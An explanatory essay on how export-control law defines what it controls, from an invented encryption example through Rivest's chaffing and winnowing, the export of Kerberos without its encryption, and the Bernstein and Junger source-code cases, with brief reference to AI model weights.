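# Controlling capabilities or artefacts in export and model-weight law

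## In what ways can a law describe the thing it controls?

An export control is a law that requires people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. States use these laws to keep weapons, and civilian items with military uses, away from their rivals. The United States applies them to machine tools, toxins, computer chips and encryption software, and has tried to apply them to the files that hold an AI model.

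People who don't want to ask permission can look for gaps in how a law describes what it controls. If the law names encryption, someone may find a way to keep messages secret that does not count as encryption, as the cryptographer Ronald Rivest did in 1998 with "chaffing and winnowing". If it names chips above a certain speed, a manufacturer can build one that runs just below that speed. A drafter can try to prevent this by describing what a thing can do, or what someone intends to do with it, but exporters and officials then have to work out what the description covers.

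### How an export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules for civilian items with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An "item" may be a physical good, a piece of software, or "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use something. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, the regulations cover nearly everything inside the United States, nearly everything of American origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or were produced with American technology. An item covered by the regulations does not necessarily need a licence.

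Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on a list. BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read it. The Commerce Control List has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and each is divided into the same five groups: equipment, production and test gear, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, the entry that the United States wrote for AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry also gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a chart of countries, where an X means that the shipment needs a licence.

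BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item being shipped to Chad. The item's (imaginary) entry on the control list lists national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but none under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, so it doesn't apply, but another might. The same item might not need a licence if sent to a different country. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list get the label EAR99, and exporters can ship them freely to most places.

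According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software stops being subject to the EAR once somebody has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion therefore depends on what somebody has done with the information, not on how dangerous it is, with two exceptions. Internet files that are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm stay subject to the EAR even after publication, as does encryption software unless it meets extra conditions. BIS treats a printed book of encryption source code as outside the EAR, but the same code on a CD-ROM remains subject to it unless it meets those conditions.

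An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. Under the same part of the regulations, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing the person the technology or talking about it can count as a release. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. Releasing object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, does not count as a deemed export.

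Catch-all controls supplement the list by restricting exports according to their end use or end user. eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* applies "in addition to" the list's licence requirements and covers every item subject to the EAR, so even an ordinary pump can need a licence if it is intended for a restricted nuclear use. Other sections do the same for missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence. According to BIS, a catch-all binds an exporter who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user, or whom BIS has informed of it. BIS can inform all exporters at once, for instance by adding a company to a public list, or it can send a single firm what exporters call an is-informed letter. To send one under the nuclear section, BIS needs to find only "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" the activity in question. It can do so without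 changing the control list, and goods already in transit must stop until the exporter has a licence.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A modern AI model is a fairly short program together with a very long list of numbers, called weights. To set the weights during training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers often give in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model on suitable hardware without asking its developer. A model is open-weight if the developer lets everyone download the weights, and closed-weight if the developer keeps them and sells access over the internet.

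Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original run. It produces a new file with different numbers, and the new model may do almost everything the old one did and something else as well. In distillation, someone collects the answers that one model, the teacher, gives to many questions, and trains another, the student, to give similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without copying any of its weights, and it may have a different size and design. A law that names a particular file of weights therefore has two problems, because a fine-tuned model is an altered copy of that file and a distilled model is not a copy.

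### Five rules for one program

In an invented example, a company sells the general public a program called Tansy 2.0 for sending secret messages. The sender and recipient share a secret key, a string of 128 ones and zeros, which Tansy uses to scramble the text at one end and restore it at the other. The company's government wants only to stop foreign armies from exchanging messages that its own intelligence service cannot read. Its drafter could require a licence to export any of the following.

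- An artefact rule names a particular thing: "Tansy, version 2.0".
- A mechanism rule names a way of working: "software that encrypts, that is, uses a secret key to make readable data unreadable".
- A proxy threshold puts a measurable number in place of the property that the government cares about: "software that encrypts with a key longer than 64 bits".
- A function rule names what a thing can do, however it does it: "software with which two people can exchange messages that an interceptor cannot read".
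- A purpose rule turns on what a thing is for: "software that its maker designed for military messages, or that the exporter knows an army will use for them".

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and about 585 years to try every 64-bit key. A million such computers could try every 64-bit key in about five hours, but would need hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe for 128-bit keys. A 64-bit threshold is therefore sensible if the intelligence service has a million of these machines, though it may become outdated when the service buys faster ones.

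The table sets the five rules against eight exports. The second column shows whether the government's own aim calls for a licence.

| Export | Licence wanted? | Artefact | Mechanism | Threshold | Function | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tansy 2.0, to a foreign army | yes | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| The same program under a new name, to the army | yes | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught |
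| A version that scrambles three times over with three separate 64-bit keys, to the army | yes | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| A program that leaves messages readable but buries them among decoys that only the recipient can sort out, to the army | yes | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Tansy 2.0, to a wholesaler who secretly supplies the army | yes | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
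| Tansy 2.0, to a foreign hospital | no | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| A program that locks films with a 128-bit key so that only subscribers can watch, to a cinema chain | no | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| A weak Tansy with a 40-bit key, to the army | no | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |

The artefact rule is the easiest to obey because a customs officer can apply it by reading the label, but it is also the easiest to evade because an exporter can change the label. Extending the rule to "anything derived from it" would address relabelling, but someone would then have to decide how much of Tansy can change before the result is a different program. The mechanism rule still applies after relabelling, but it misses the decoys, which achieve secrecy by another method. It also covers the film lock, which uses the controlled method but cannot carry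 an army's messages. The threshold rule correctly exempts the weak version. However, the company's engineers know exactly where the threshold is, and they can use three passes with permitted keys to make a product that is much harder to break than one using a single pass.

The function rule works best against the army and would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. It also covers the hospital's copy, because the program can do the same thing for the hospital as for the army. Its phrase "cannot read" means little until somebody specifies who is trying to read, with what machines and for how long. The purpose rule lets the hospital have its software, but it misses the sale to the wholesaler, because the company believed the wholesaler's story. It also covers the weak version, which the intelligence service might have been glad to see the army buy.

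Real regulations mix these wordings, often in one sentence. For example, the exception for firearm files in the definition of "published" specifies a kind of thing (an electronic file on the internet), what the file is ready to do (go into a machine that makes a gun), and the particular control list entries it must relate to.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its aim gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that its aim gives reason to cover. The mechanism rule is both, because it covers the film lock and misses the decoys. These judgments depend on the rule's stated aim. A government that wanted no foreigner to have secret messages, for example, would want the rule to cover the sale to the hospital.

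Over-inclusion has a built-in remedy in export law, since an official can grant the hospital a licence. Applying takes time and paperwork and may lose the exporter a sale, but the official sees the case. When a rule is under-inclusive, no licence application alerts officials to the exports it misses. Under-inclusion also tends to grow, because exporters can read the rule and design products that fall outside it. Drafters therefore have some reason to err on the broad side where licences are quick and cheap, and much less reason where they take months. Catch-all controls and is-informed letters partly remedy gaps in the list, but only where the exporter or BIS knows enough about the transaction to act.

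### Rules and standards

Legal scholars also distinguish rules from standards, a distinction that cuts across the five wordings. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislator has fixed its content in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge or official decides later what it required of a particular driver. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicators who judge them. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is.

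A rule is worth the work of drafting when thousands of exporters face the same question about the same kind of product, since the drafter answers it once for all of them. The work is less worthwhile when the product changes every few months and the drafter has to start again.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, a distinction he restated in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Both rules and standards can be crude or elaborate. Some of the rules' misfit in the table comes from crudeness, and more detailed drafting could remove it by adding exceptions for hospitals and film locks. The decoy program is harder to address because nobody can write a provision in advance for a method that nobody has thought of, unless the provision is broad enough to leave part of its content to be decided later.

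Artefact rules and thresholds are, almost by nature, rules in Kaplow's sense. A function rule can be either a rule or a standard. "Messages that an interceptor cannot read" is a standard, whereas "messages that a named laboratory has failed to read within thirty days" is a rule. The second version creates a new gap for programs whose messages only that laboratory fails to read in that time. The is-informed letter combines a standard with a rule. "Unacceptable risk" is clearly a standard, but BIS applies it before the shipment leaves or, at worst, while it is in transit, and the company receives a rule about one transaction or one customer.

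The timing matters more when a breach is a crime. Wilful violations of American export law carry up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. American courts will not enforce a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the requirement that a violation be wilful gives some further protection to an exporter who makes an honest mistake. Even so, Tansy's seller could not find out whether the function rule covered the product, because an intelligence service closely guards whether it can read a message. The 64-bit threshold gives the seller complete notice, and gives the same notice to whoever designs the version with three keys. An is-informed letter also gives its recipient clear notice, but a competitor with an identical product may keep shipping if it has received no letter and does not know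 of the forbidden use.

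## Can a message be kept secret without encryption?

The decoy program in the Tansy example copies a real scheme. Ronald Rivest, an MIT computer scientist and co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, posted a paper about it on his website in March 1998. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest 1998) describes how two people can exchange messages that nobody else can read, without doing anything he thought the law counted as encryption.

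The American government was then trying to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) set out the policy in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Encryption exports needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless the product qualified for an exception. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could qualify after a quick review. Products with 56-bit keys could qualify if the manufacturer promised to work on "key recovery", which lets officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge.

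Officials were much more relaxed about authentication, which means checking who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. In January 1998, two months before Rivest's paper, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (1998) expanded the notes to ECCN 5A002, the entry for information-security equipment. The expanded notes excluded several kinds of product from that entry, including equipment that calculates a message authentication code.

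### Tags, wheat and chaff

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short number, called a tag, that the sender attaches to a text. The sender calculates the tag from the text and a secret key shared with the receiver, using a public formula. The text stays readable. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Somebody who changes the text without knowing the key has to guess the new tag, and with a 64-bit tag a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion tries.

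Rivest turned this into a way of keeping secrets in four steps.

1. The sender splits the message into packets and numbers them.
2. The sender calculates a tag for each packet from its number, its contents and the key.
3. The sender, or somebody else, adds false packets that have the same numbers, believable contents and random tags.
4. The receiver checks every tag and throws away the packets whose tags are wrong, which leaves the message.

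In Rivest's example, Alice sends a message to Bob. Rivest called the real packets wheat and the false ones chaff, so adding false packets is "chaffing" and discarding them is "winnowing". Bob needs no new software, because receivers in ordinary packet systems already discard packets with bad tags.

| Number | Real packet | Tag | False packet | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hi Bob | 465231 | Hi Larry | 532105 |
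| 2 | Meet me at | 782290 | I'll call you at | 793122 |
| 3 | 7PM | 344287 | 6PM | 891231 |
| 4 | Love-Alice | 312265 | Yours-Susan | 553419 |

An eavesdropper sees all eight packets without the column headings. Taking one packet for each number gives 16 possible messages, including one in which Susan is going to call Larry at six. The secrecy is weak, since the eavesdropper still learns that somebody plans to meet or telephone somebody at six or seven. It also depends on false packets that read like real ones, because anyone can tell random letters from English.

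Rivest's stronger version puts a single bit in each packet and pairs every real packet with a false one that has the same number and the opposite bit. An eavesdropper sees both a 0 and a 1 at every position, each with a tag, so the stream contains every possible message of that length. Only someone with the key can tell which one Alice sent.

The tags have to look random for this to work, and not every MAC has that property. Rivest gave the example of a MAC that appends the last bit of the message to an otherwise good tag. It would still authenticate well, but it would help an eavesdropper pick out the wheat.

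Subscribers to a cryptography mailing list soon found another weakness. If Alice restarts the packet numbers at 1 for every message and keeps the same key, the correct tag for "0 at position 1" is always the same, while the random tags keep changing. After a few messages, an eavesdropper can identify the correct tags. Johnson (1998), in *Rivest's Chaffing and Winnowing*, agreed that this was a flaw and suggested mixing a fresh random value into each message.

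### How good is the secrecy?

In *The Security of Chaffing and Winnowing* (2000), the cryptographers Bellare and Boldyreva judged the scheme by the standards used for ordinary encryption. They first had to define it, because it was hard to say which of the more complicated variants obeyed Rivest's rules.

Their definition starts from an ordinary authentication channel, which holds the key, tags whatever the sender passes to it and delivers only what arrives with a valid tag. Three other procedures work with the channel, and none of them has the key. The first turns the message into pieces for tagging, the second mixes in false packets, and the third reassembles the message from the pieces that the channel delivers. The third procedure receives no tags and no indication that the channel has dropped any packets.

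They then imagined an adversary who can have messages of their own choosing sent under the secret key. The adversary names two messages of equal length, receives the packets for one of them, and guesses which it was. The adversary's "advantage" is the probability of answering "the first" when it was the first, minus the probability of giving that answer when it was the second. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and an adversary who is always right has an advantage of 1. For the one-bit scheme, Bellare and Boldyreva proved that

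advantage against the scheme ≤ 2 × advantage in telling the MAC from a random function,

where both adversaries have the same computing time. So if nobody can tell the tags from random numbers with an advantage of more than one in a billion, nobody can beat the scheme with an advantage of more than two in a billion.

The proof assumes that packet numbers never repeat under one key. With 32-bit numbers, Alice has to change keys after about 4.3 billion bits, or 537 megabytes. The proof also doesn't cover adversaries who can send their own packets to the receiver and watch what happens. Rivest's phrase "perfect confidentiality" is therefore too strong, but proofs for popular methods of using ordinary ciphers depend on the same kind of assumption. Someone who trusts those methods has about as much reason to trust the one-bit scheme.

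### What the secrecy costs

Rivest suggested a 32-bit serial number and a 64-bit tag, which with one bit of message make a 97-bit packet. Each message bit needs a real packet and a false one, or 194 bits in total, so Alice sends 194,000 bytes to convey a 1,000-byte message.

Bellare and Boldyreva reported two ways to save bandwidth that the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher had suggested. Alice could send only one packet per bit, choosing at random between the real and the false one, and Bob would flip the bit whenever the tag was wrong. This halves the number of packets. Or she could tag each byte and send only the tag, leaving Bob to try the 256 possible bytes until one matches. Both methods give up some of what made the scheme legally interesting, because Bob does something that no ordinary receiver does, and in the tag-only version the packets no longer contain readable text.

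Rivest's remedy was to put the message through a "package transform" before tagging it. This scrambles the message without a secret key, so that anyone can unscramble the complete output but can read nothing if a piece is missing. Alice then sends blocks of 1,024 bits instead of single bits. An eavesdropper has to pick out exactly the right blocks, so a modest number of false ones is enough to hide the message. With 128 false blocks and a 64-bit tag on every block, a message of 1,024 blocks grows by about a fifth.

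This version was less secure than it looked. Bellare and Boldyreva pointed out that a transform can meet Rivest's definition even if each of its output blocks begins with a few zeros, which makes the random false blocks stand out. Clayton and Danezis (2002), in *Chaffinch*, found that an attacker testing different selections of blocks could reuse most of the work from one test to the next. Both papers also propose repairs. In Bellare and Boldyreva's simplest one, Alice transforms the whole message but sends only its first block by the one-bit method. If that block has 128 bits, its packets take up about 3,100 bytes however long the message is. Sending 194 bits for each bit therefore doesn't make the scheme impractical.

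### Charles, who has no key

Someone who doesn't know the key can add the false packets, because each one needs only a random tag. Rivest illustrated this with a story.

Alice and Bob want to authenticate their messages and don't care who reads them. Because of a bug, Alice's software puts a single bit in each packet. Her packets go first to her internet provider, which Charles runs. For each one, Charles adds another packet with the opposite bit and a random authentication tag. From there on, only Bob can read Alice's messages. Neither Alice nor Bob has changed any software or asked for secrecy, and Charles has no key to give to the police.

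The police could tap the line between Alice and Charles, where the text is still readable, though it might be hard to do that without Alice noticing. Otherwise they need the authentication key. Rivest thought no government should have this key, because anyone who holds it can forge messages as well as read them. He warned that a forger might shut down power systems or disrupt air traffic where machines obey authenticated commands.

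In a variation nobody makes false packets at all. Charles runs a satellite link and mixes Alice's packets to Bob with David's packets to Elaine. Each receiver discards the other's packets because the tags are wrong, and an outsider cannot separate the two streams. (With only two streams, Bob can read David's messages by elimination.)

### The legal argument

Rivest's case against the encryption rules has four premises.

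1. The law lets people export software that authenticates messages and restricts software that encrypts them.
2. Tagging packets is authentication, even if each packet holds a single bit.
3. Adding false packets takes no key, and is not encryption.
4. Tagging packets and then adding false ones makes a message secret.

He argued that people can therefore have secrecy without encryption, and that a government which regulates encryption to regulate secrecy "closes one door and leaves two open". The other method left open is steganography, which hides a message inside something innocent such as a picture.

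Bellare and Boldyreva's proof supports the fourth premise. The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that a process is not encryption if none of its steps is. Ordinary encryption is a counterexample. An exempt MAC program can calculate tags for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key, and the tags can be joined into a long run of random-looking bits. Flipping every bit of the message that lines up with a 1 in the run then encrypts the message without lengthening it. The result is a conventional cipher, although authentication software also calculates tags and flipping bits is simple arithmetic. Bellare and Boldyreva mention that there are many well-known ways to get privacy from a function of this kind, and that Rivest's scheme is interesting for the particular way it uses one.

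Rivest conceded that chaffing and winnowing is encryption if the word covers every technique for confidentiality, but he thought this missed how the scheme is structured. In a conventional cipher, whoever flips the bits needs the secret run of bits. Charles needs no secret, and Alice has a good reason other than secrecy to tag her packets. This difference makes it harder to say who has encrypted anything, though the messages are just as unreadable either way.

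Bellare and Boldyreva treated the disagreement as one about what "encryption" means. Cryptographers conventionally call any mechanism whose goal is privacy an encryption scheme, and they consider the authentication key a decryption key because it recovers the message. In policy debates the word seemed to mean certain mechanisms, but Bellare and Boldyreva found its exact meaning there unclear and took this to be part of Rivest's point. In the terms of the Tansy example, Rivest's scheme escapes a ban on encryption only if the ban is read as a mechanism rule, as Rivest reads it, rather than as a function rule, as a cryptographer would.

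### Did the control list cover it?

Markoff (1998), in the New York Times article *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy*, reported that several cryptography experts were uncertain whether the scheme would get past the export rules, and quoted Rivest as saying that he had proposed it to stimulate debate. In his paper, Rivest wrote that the process of making tagged one-bit packets would "presumably" not be export-controlled, though he omitted the qualifier when discussing Alice and Bob. The column *Paranoia* (1998) in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal, however, told readers that the scheme appeared to be entirely legal and that Rivest claimed it was proof against future laws too.

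The export control list was worded more broadly than the restriction on encryption in Rivest's first premise. ECCN 5A002, as quoted in Rosen's *Chaffing and winnowing*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list, controlled equipment designed or modified to use "cryptography" employing digital techniques "to ensure 'information security'". (Software had its own entry, 5D002.) Calculating a MAC is a cryptographic operation, and the drafters would have had little reason to exempt MAC equipment if they thought the entry didn't cover it. An exporter of a chaffing program would therefore have needed the exemption.

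The exemption applied only to equipment that calculates a MAC "to ensure no alteration of text has taken place, or to authenticate users", and that does not allow encryption of data or text beyond what the authentication needs. A program that tags single bits and surrounds them with decoys does use the tags to authenticate packets, but it mainly uses them so that only the recipient can find the real bits. An official could reasonably have said that the exemption was not meant for this.

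The exporter could have replied that the program didn't "allow for encryption", since it never transforms the text. But that reopens the dispute about what "encryption" means, and puts the exporter at a disadvantage, because it is now asking for an exemption from an entry about ensuring information security. The exporter's case looks weak for a single product sold as a way to keep messages secret. Rosen thought that the entry covered chaffing and winnowing. He was also amused that another exemption, for fixed coding techniques, seemed to apply to the package transform, even though the transform uses encryption algorithms.

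Rosen began his message by saying that he had been "notified" that the scheme violated the export regulations. He didn't say who had notified him, so this is hearsay, not a ruling. The Bureau of Export Administration's 1996 rule also suggests a violation but doesn't settle the matter. In it, the bureau said that people abroad could use encryption software to keep information secret and so harm national security, and that it controlled such software for its "functional capacity to encrypt". The bureau was worried about secrecy, but its wording still relies on "encrypt", the word in dispute.

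The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items*, a set of amendments from September 1998, lists its changes at length but does not mention chaffing. This omission shows little, because the amendments mostly answered comments on the 1996 rule, and the deadline for those comments had passed more than a year before Rivest's paper. The basic difficulty remains, since BIS's current definition of authentication covers access control only where there is "no encryption of files or text", with an exception for passwords and similar data.

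### Could a broader law stop it?

Johnson thought the scheme got around the letter of the law, or at least appeared to, but not its spirit. The government wanted to keep "bad guys" from communicating in ways its spies could not read, and chaffing lets them communicate that way. He advised anyone who wanted to use the loophole to hurry, because officials could close it by redefining "encryption software". He wrote that people had become fixated on how things work rather than on what they do.

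Rivest answered this in his April revision by adding a corrupt police officer. The earlier text, which survives in a mailing-list post, McLellan (1998), *Rivest's Wheat & Chaff*, already had Charles and the warning about authentication keys. In the added example, Alice and Bob exchange tagged packets and want no secrecy. The officer secretly adds chaff, then shows the result to a judge as grounds for demanding the authentication key, or has the pair prosecuted under a law against secret messages. Rivest asked how they could defend themselves, when all they had done was authenticate their packets. He took this to show the "difficulty (or impossibility) of drafting any kind of reasonable law" against encryption or confidentiality technology.

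The story does show that a law shouldn't punish people merely because others can't read their messages. But legislators can require proof that the accused meant to hide something. This would give Alice and Bob a defence, though they might still have trouble convincing a court that the chaff was not theirs. Legislators can also require people to hand over the message instead of the key, which Alice and Bob could easily do.

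Britain passed a law of this kind in 2000, and Clayton and Danezis designed a chaffing system, Chaffinch, with it in mind. Under Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which was not yet in force when they wrote, the authorities can order someone to put protected information into "an intelligible form". Refusing can bring up to two years in prison, but there are defences, such as not having a suitable key. Since the order is normally for readable text, it makes little difference whether the system has anything called a decryption key. In special circumstances the authorities can demand keys, but the Act forbids them to demand signature keys, which are used only to authenticate. This partly addresses Rivest's worry about forgery.

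So "impossibility" was too strong a word. Clayton and Danezis were unsure that a court would agree that Chaffinch was not encryption. They avoided one scrambling method partly because it used a session key, which a court might take for an encryption key. They also admitted that a judge might still decide that the whole system was, in practice, encryption.

Such a law is hard to enforce. A Chaffinch transmission contains an innocent cover message and room for up to fifteen others, each of which serves as chaff for the rest. A user who receives an order reveals the cover message and a random value that lets the authorities confirm that the message is in the transmission. They get no key and cannot show that there are other messages. Rivest noticed the same possibility in 1998. His one-bit scheme would leave the authorities even worse off, because the stream contains every message of the right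 length and they couldn't check any answer without the key.

### Two programs and a pipe

The story of the corrupt officer has little bearing on export law. That law restricts the shipping of software, so Alice does not become an exporter when someone else adds packets to her mail. Charles's role is more of a problem for export law, because if two people can each do half the work, an exporter can sell the halves as separate products.

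Within days of Rivest's paper, Dukhovni (1998), in *Yet another angle on Rivest's chaffing and export control*, sketched a way to do this with three separate programs. The first, a small one, tags each bit of a file, and the second inserts a false block before or after each real one. The user joins them with a pipe, a standard feature of many operating systems that feeds one program's output into another. At the other end, the third program checks the tags and discards the false blocks. Dukhovni thought that none of the three programs was subject to control by itself, and that officials would have no success trying to control pipes.

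He also considered the possibility that officials would restrict the tagging of single bits. Another small program could write each bit out as a whole byte, so the tagging program would be handling ordinary bytes. He thought the weak point was the program that adds the chaff, because it needs a good source of random numbers and has no obvious innocent use.

Broadening the definition of encryption, as Johnson suggested, isn't enough on its own, because the programs keep a message secret only in combination. The tagging program leaves its text readable, the chaff program has no key, and the third program just discards packets with bad tags. A drafter would have to treat programs that people use together as one item, or extend the rule to parts. The 1996 rule did extend to components "specifically designed or modified" for encryption items. An official who accepted the broad meaning of encryption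 could have classed the chaff program as such a component, since it had no other use.

Restricting the chaff program would probably not have achieved much. The program only has to copy each packet with the opposite bit and a random tag, and a competent programmer abroad could write it in an afternoon. If Charles were abroad, he could run it there without anything suspicious leaving the United States. The MAC is much harder to design well, and officials had just exempted it because they wanted people to be able to authenticate messages.

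## How did export law deal with encryption that was left out or switched off?

Years before Dukhovni sketched his three programs, American developers had found a simpler way to divide the work. They released software without its encryption, and somebody abroad put it back. The State Department licensed most encryption software as a munition until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over. Both departments had to decide how much could be missing from a program before it stopped counting as encryption software.

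### Kerberos without its encryption

MIT built Kerberos in the 1980s to let people on a computer network prove who they were. A central server shares a secret key with each user, based on the user's password, and the user proves their identity by decrypting a message that the server encrypted with that key. Kerberos used DES, the American government's standard 56-bit cipher, mainly for this authentication, but a DES library can encrypt any data. According to the *eBones p9.README*, Kerberos programs for remote login and file copying used such library routines to encrypt all their network traffic.

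MIT made an export version of Kerberos called Bones. Horowitz (1995) explained in *Re: kerberos5 exportability* that MIT removed the whole DES library and every call to it, meaning each line where the program handed a job to the library. Several DES libraries already existed outside the United States, but without the calls a foreigner couldn't simply add one. Eric Young, a programmer at Bond University in Australia, recalled that MIT had run a program called "parania" (presumably piranha) over Kerberos, "and that left Bones". Young (1995) wrote in *Re: NSA and the NCSA/Apache web servers* that the result was a "working" authentication system that encrypted nothing. It ran, but it gave no real protection against impostors.

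Young put the encryption back and called the result eBones. The announcement, which Oxbrow (1990) forwarded to the Kerberos mailing list in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*, lists the compressed file sizes. The patch that restored the encryption calls was 16 kilobytes and Young's DES library was 33, out of 666 for the complete package. So roughly 93% of eBones, including the server and the network programs, had come from MIT. The rest came from Australia and used DES, a cipher the American government had itself published in 1977.

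Young had more trouble with compatibility. *Re: So much for kerberos in Ultrix 4.0* (Young, 1990) points out that a user in Australia could log in to a computer at MIT only if Young's routines behaved exactly like MIT's. He had no American copy to test them against. By 1995 he believed that other people had fixed this problem and that eBones worked fully with MIT's version. The export rules therefore caused foreign users some inconvenience for a few years, but those users had the encryption from 1990.

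The reference work *Kerberos 4* explains that eBones was free of American controls because its encryption came from outside the United States. That can't be the whole reason. American export law still applies to American software once it is abroad, so Bones, the American software eBones was built on, also had to be freely exportable.

John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner against encryption controls, asked the State Department in January 1994 to confirm that Bones was exportable. He argued that it was publicly available and contained "no encryption routines or hooks for encryption". A hook is a place in a program where encryption can be attached, such as a call to a missing library. Gilmore also complained that officials avoided saying exactly what was exportable so that people would export less out of caution.

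Other exporters were more cautious. Greg Rose, whose message Young was answering in 1995, had asked the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze to publish his file-encryption system without the cryptography. Blaze refused because AT&T's lawyers thought this would still be illegal. "The hooks are as important as the crypto code", Rose wrote. For the next version of Kerberos, Horowitz suggested replacing DES with a dummy routine and leaving the rest unchanged, so that the encryption would be very easy to restore. He wouldn't have relied on this without asking the State Department first.

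Young's work outlasted the rules that prompted it. After writing his DES library for eBones, he wrote a package for encrypting web traffic that grew into OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries in the world. A file of instructions for using the library with Bones, with a comment signed eay (Young's login name), stayed in the OpenSSL source code long after anyone needed it.

### A hash function becomes a cipher

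A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Programmers use hash functions to detect whether a file has changed. Around 1990, American officials restricted the export of ciphers but let people export hash functions.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, thought this was silly because anyone with a good hash function can easily make a cipher from it. His program Snuffle feeds the secret key and some other data into a hash function, then combines the random-looking output with the message, much as a cipher made from MAC tags does. Snuffle is a short wrapper around the hash function, which performs nearly all the difficult steps.

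In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle. It told him the program was a munition and he would need a licence. When he asked separately about his academic paper, his two source files and his written explanations, it again said he needed a licence. It did not say that the paper and the explanations needed no licence until 1995, after he had sued.

The restriction on ciphers clearly covered Snuffle, which encrypts openly. But it applied only to the wrapper, which a competent programmer could write after reading Bernstein's paper. The hash function, which was the difficult part, could be exported freely. Once the paper could be too, requiring a licence for the source files protected very little.

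### Two courts on source code

Bernstein argued that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the government replied that source code is different from other writing because a computer can turn it into a working machine. The trial judge sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed. They held that cryptographers write source code partly to explain their ideas to each other, and that it doesn't lose its protection just because it also makes a computer do something. The scheme made people ask permission before they spoke, without firm time limits on officials or adequate court review. The two judges left open whether object code, which few people can read, deserves the same protection.

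The third judge thought that people mostly use encryption source code to encrypt, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but not that they were unconstitutional for everyone.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to the trial judge. She dismissed it in 2003 because the government no longer threatened to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

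Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but needed a licence to post most of the programs. He sued and lost in 1998, when the trial judge held that encryption source code was essentially a functional device. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate.

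The Sixth Circuit said that courts should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction reduces it without burdening speech more than necessary. The court didn't decide whether the old rules met this test, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed ones. The old rules might have met the test for an unpublished cipher that foreigners couldn't match. The government would have found it harder to justify restricting Snuffle's source files, given what it already allowed people to export.

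### Products with a hole in them

Suppose an American company sells a mail program with an "encrypt" button that sends the message to whatever encryption routines the user has put in a certain folder. The company ships the program with the folder empty, and a customer in Finland adds a strong cipher from a Finnish website. As with Bones, everything except the cipher has been exported, but this customer needs no patch because the program still contains the calls to encryption routines.

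Officials called this "crypto-with-a-hole". The formal term is "open cryptographic interface", which BIS still defines as a mechanism designed to let customers or others "insert cryptographic functionality" without the manufacturer's help. Because the definition depends on what the interface is designed for and who can use it, it can apply before anyone has added a cipher. A manufacturer can close the interface by making the program accept only routines that the manufacturer has digitally signed. A Finnish customer then has to go through an American company, which officials can regulate.

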